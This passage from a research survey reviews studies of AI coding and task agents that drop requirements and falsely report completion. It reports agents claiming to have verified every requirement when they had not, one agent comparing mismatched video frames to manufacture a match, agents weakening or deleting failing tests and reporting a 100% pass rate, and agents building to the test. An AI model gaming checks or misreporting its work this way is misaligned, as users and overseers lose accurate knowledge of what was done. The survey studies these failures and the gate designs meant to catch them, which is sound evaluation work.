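The claim about weaker models is only partly right. Nemotron-3 120B solved far fewer bugs than the two strongest models, yet the plan didn't help it. The checklist also helped the smaller Qwen model less than the larger one, but the directive gate raised the smaller model's score by a further 36 to 39 points. A weak model may need to be told what to do next, because a list helps only if the model acts on it. In *From Plan to Action*, the models that gained most from a plan were those that didn't already work that way, and they weren't necessarily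 weak.

There is little evidence on whether plans and checklists help more on longer tasks. The largest Nemotron took a median of 108 turns without a plan, and having a plan didn't raise its success. The simulated projects all had 44 turns, so they can't show whether a checklist becomes more useful as projects get longer.

The measures also limit what these studies can show about dropped requirements. The coding ablation mainly measures overall success, and its count of runs without an edit identifies only agents that never started the fix. *From Plan to Action* counts skipped phases of work, and AdaPlanBench counts broken constraints. Only the study of simulated projects counts requested actions that the agent left out, and its simulated user usually requests one step at a time. None of the four studies gives an agent a single request with many parts and compares how many parts it leaves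 untouched with and without a to-do list.

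## Final checks that pass incomplete work: failed Terminal-Bench runs

An agent's last chance to catch a dropped requirement is the check it makes before it stops. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how that check fails. They ran the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen scaffold on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The model solved 18, and the researchers read the records of the other 45.

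Of the 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. In three of these, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but dismissed it as a fault in its own test, a problem it had already fixed, or behaviour that existed before it started. Each time, the hidden grader failed the work on the point the agent had dismissed.

Compaction occurred in only one of the 63 tasks, so it doesn't explain these failures. A missing reminder doesn't explain them either, because openJiuwen's prompt to re-check every stated requirement before finishing appeared in 54 tasks. The researchers compared pairs of runs in different scaffolds and found that this prompt led to extra testing but never decided the outcome.

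These figures count false claims of completion, not dropped requirements, and come from one run per task. Advani found a similar share in a test of agents that operate personal apps, with false claims of success in 75.8% of failures among systems that signal completion. Some of those failures were clearly omissions, since the agents read the data in an app, changed nothing and reported the task complete.

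*RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, suggests that agents often already have the evidence that they failed. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%, mostly without looking again. When a fresh model was given only the final camera images, which the agent had already seen, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These figures don't show how often the fresh model would reject a finished task.

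### A comparison between the wrong frames

In one Terminal-Bench task, Kimi K3 had to design the circuitry of an 8-bit game console. The console's simulated video output had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel, but the agent received only a test program, not the picture. It therefore wrote its own software model of the console to generate a substitute picture. This worked well at first, and real repairs cut the mismatch by more than 99%.

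The agent then changed the comparison instead of fixing the remaining fault. It kept the circuit's output at frame 40 and moved its software model to frame 60. The two pictures matched exactly, and the agent took this as proof. When the scaffold prompted it to re-check its work, it spent seven more turns on the same comparison and again reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong, about 0.2%.

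Comparing different frames could be legitimate if the two simulations start at different times. But the agent would need separate evidence of the delay, because two frames can match even when the circuit has a fault. The same model removed the fault and passed every test in another scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, so it was capable of completing the task.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes cruder changes of this kind. An agent replaced a test that required a value to equal 5 with one that accepted almost any value except zero. In another case, the agent deleted the failing test after several failed repairs. Its final report was marked "COMPLETED" and showed a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

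### Checks built from the work instead of the request

Suppose the shop's developer asks for a discount code with four rules. The agent overlooks the rule about gift cards and misreads the expiry date. Before stopping, it goes through its changes to the code and writes a test for each one:

| Requirement | What the agent did | Its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Take 10% off | Correct | Passes |
| Allow one use per customer | Correct | Passes |
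| Exclude gift cards | Nothing | None |
| Accept the code through 31 December | Rejects it from the start of that day | Expects a rejection that day, so it passes |

All three tests pass, and the agent reports that the discount code is ready. The agent can't find the missing gift-card rule by rereading its changes, because it wrote no code for that rule. It would find the omission by going through the developer's four sentences, but it might still miss the expiry error, since it could misread the same sentence twice. In one WideSWE task, the agent's tests passed because they were based on the same misreading as its code.

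*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a larger example, in which agents wrote a version of `make`, a standard tool for building software. It passed all of the agents' own tests, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

Checking the whole request helps, but less than one might hope. In *FeatureArc*, ten agents extended software features in stages. They ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Since 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests, an agent's passing tests were weak evidence of success. Stages passed 54.9% of the time when the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion, and 42.1% when they exercised only some. A similar gap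 remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage.

Agents also tended to ignore failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

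In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested whether a separate checker catches more faults than the builder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. When run on 46 versions of the services, each with a deliberate fault, those tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. The same model in a fresh context, working first from the specification alone and then with the code as well, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85.1%, so the fresh context seems to have helped more than a change of model, although the study compared only one pair of models.

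The builder's own programs were all correct, but it had not tested some of the work. For example, it correctly linked the user, rather than the login session, to the keys that prevent duplicate payments, but none of its tests checked this. If a later change broke that link, the builder's tests would still pass.

### Stating progress during a task

Some scaffolds rely on the model to report whether work remains. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested how well models do this in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: needs information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program replayed the conversation to determine the true stage, but it counted either of the first two labels as correct if the agent had not yet acted.

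Of the 11 models that ran all the telecom tasks, four usually left out the label. The table shows how often some of the others gave the right label.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not include a penalty for a formatting error. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every label in JSON, so it would score zero under strict rules.

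Most wrong labels understated progress, so models don't have a general tendency to overstate it. The five models that did worst partway through named an earlier stage in 82 to 90% of their wrong labels at that point, and declared completion too soon in the rest. GPT-6 Astra also named earlier stages when it was wrong after completion, perhaps because it was waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved.

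However, the situation can make false claims of completion more likely. In a second experiment with scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to being finished. The experiment made both changes together, so it can't show which one mattered. An agent may also have meant only that its own share was complete, as the subagents did in the gift-wrap example. A scaffold that treated this as completion of the whole task would stop too early.

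A reminder at the end of the prompt raised correct reporting by at most 9.3 percentage points, far too little to make reports during the task as reliable as those at the end. Agents whose runs depended on the labels completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. Of the runs that depended on labels, 22.7% ended because a label was missing, but only 1.6% ended with a premature claim of completion. The two groups had different instructions, which may explain some of the 13-point gap.

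Agents can also make the opposite mistake and finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored finishing and reporting separately in simulated homes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the required state in about 40% of episodes. Doubao reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL.

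### A completion check the worker cannot edit

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, propose taking the completion decision away from the agent. Their system has a worker, which is the agent, a separate checking program called a gate, and a fixed budget. It works like this:

1. The worker edits the files it is allowed to change.
2. The scaffold stops the run if the worker has altered the gate or its reference data.
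3. The gate reads the files, but not the worker's messages, and passes or rejects the work.
4. If the work passes, the run ends as done. If the gate rejects it, the worker tries again until the budget runs out.

The researchers prove that when a job ends as done, the record contains a pass from the gate for every part of it, though they do not prove that the work deserved to pass. The guarantee follows from the procedure, because only a pass can produce that ending and no step reads the worker's claim. They also prove that the number of attempts is limited.

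One of the researchers' own gates checked a set of accounts by confirming that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The prompt prohibited deletions, but the gate didn't check for them. The researchers found 47 faults in their gates, most of which let defective work through.

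After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results. The researchers then tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content, and the same gates accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%). One gate passed a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings but nothing under them. The second test is more relevant here because an agent that drops a requirement could easily leave an empty section like this.

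Retries can make false acceptance more likely. If a gate wrongly accepts 23.3% of incomplete versions and the worker submits four of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.767⁴, or about 65%, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, since a fixed program gives the same verdict each time it reads the same file. The 23.3% was measured on versions deliberately damaged to test the gates, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

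A gate also can't enforce a requirement that it doesn't check. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a library, which is code for other programs to use. When they could run the tests, they put what the tests checked for into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. A gate that only checked for ticks on a to-do list would also be weak, because the worker supplies the ticks. Anthropic's evaluator agent avoids that problem by testing the running app.

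### The cost of stricter checks

A strict check can reject good work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) evaluated test suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30 to 56% of the suites accepted a correct program written by people, and the suites rejected 13 to 84% of the wrong programs. Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but rejected the fewest wrong ones.

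Sion and April had a similar problem. Their most thorough checker blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because their software couldn't run some of its tests. After they fixed this, the checker still blocked eight. Fewer than 1% of its tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. The separate checks also used about 67,000 to 126,000 extra tokens per run.

Agents already spend a lot on checking. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. In one scaffold, the model ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs. In 80 to 87% of those runs, it then submitted the code it already had. In a second scaffold, SWE-agent, the commands after the first pass accounted for 66% of the cost.

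Stopping at the first pass would be risky, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Yang and colleagues also tried stopping once the tests had passed twice on the same code. In new runs with the first scaffold, this cut the cost by 23% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, though they couldn't rule out a larger loss. In SWE-agent, the success rate fell by 2.8 points, because that agent more often changed its code after the second pass.

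Each of those tasks concerns a single bug, so a passing test covers much more of the request than it would in the eight-part shop example. For the shop request, comparing it with the list of changed files would reveal the two untouched items with far less work than running 18 more commands.
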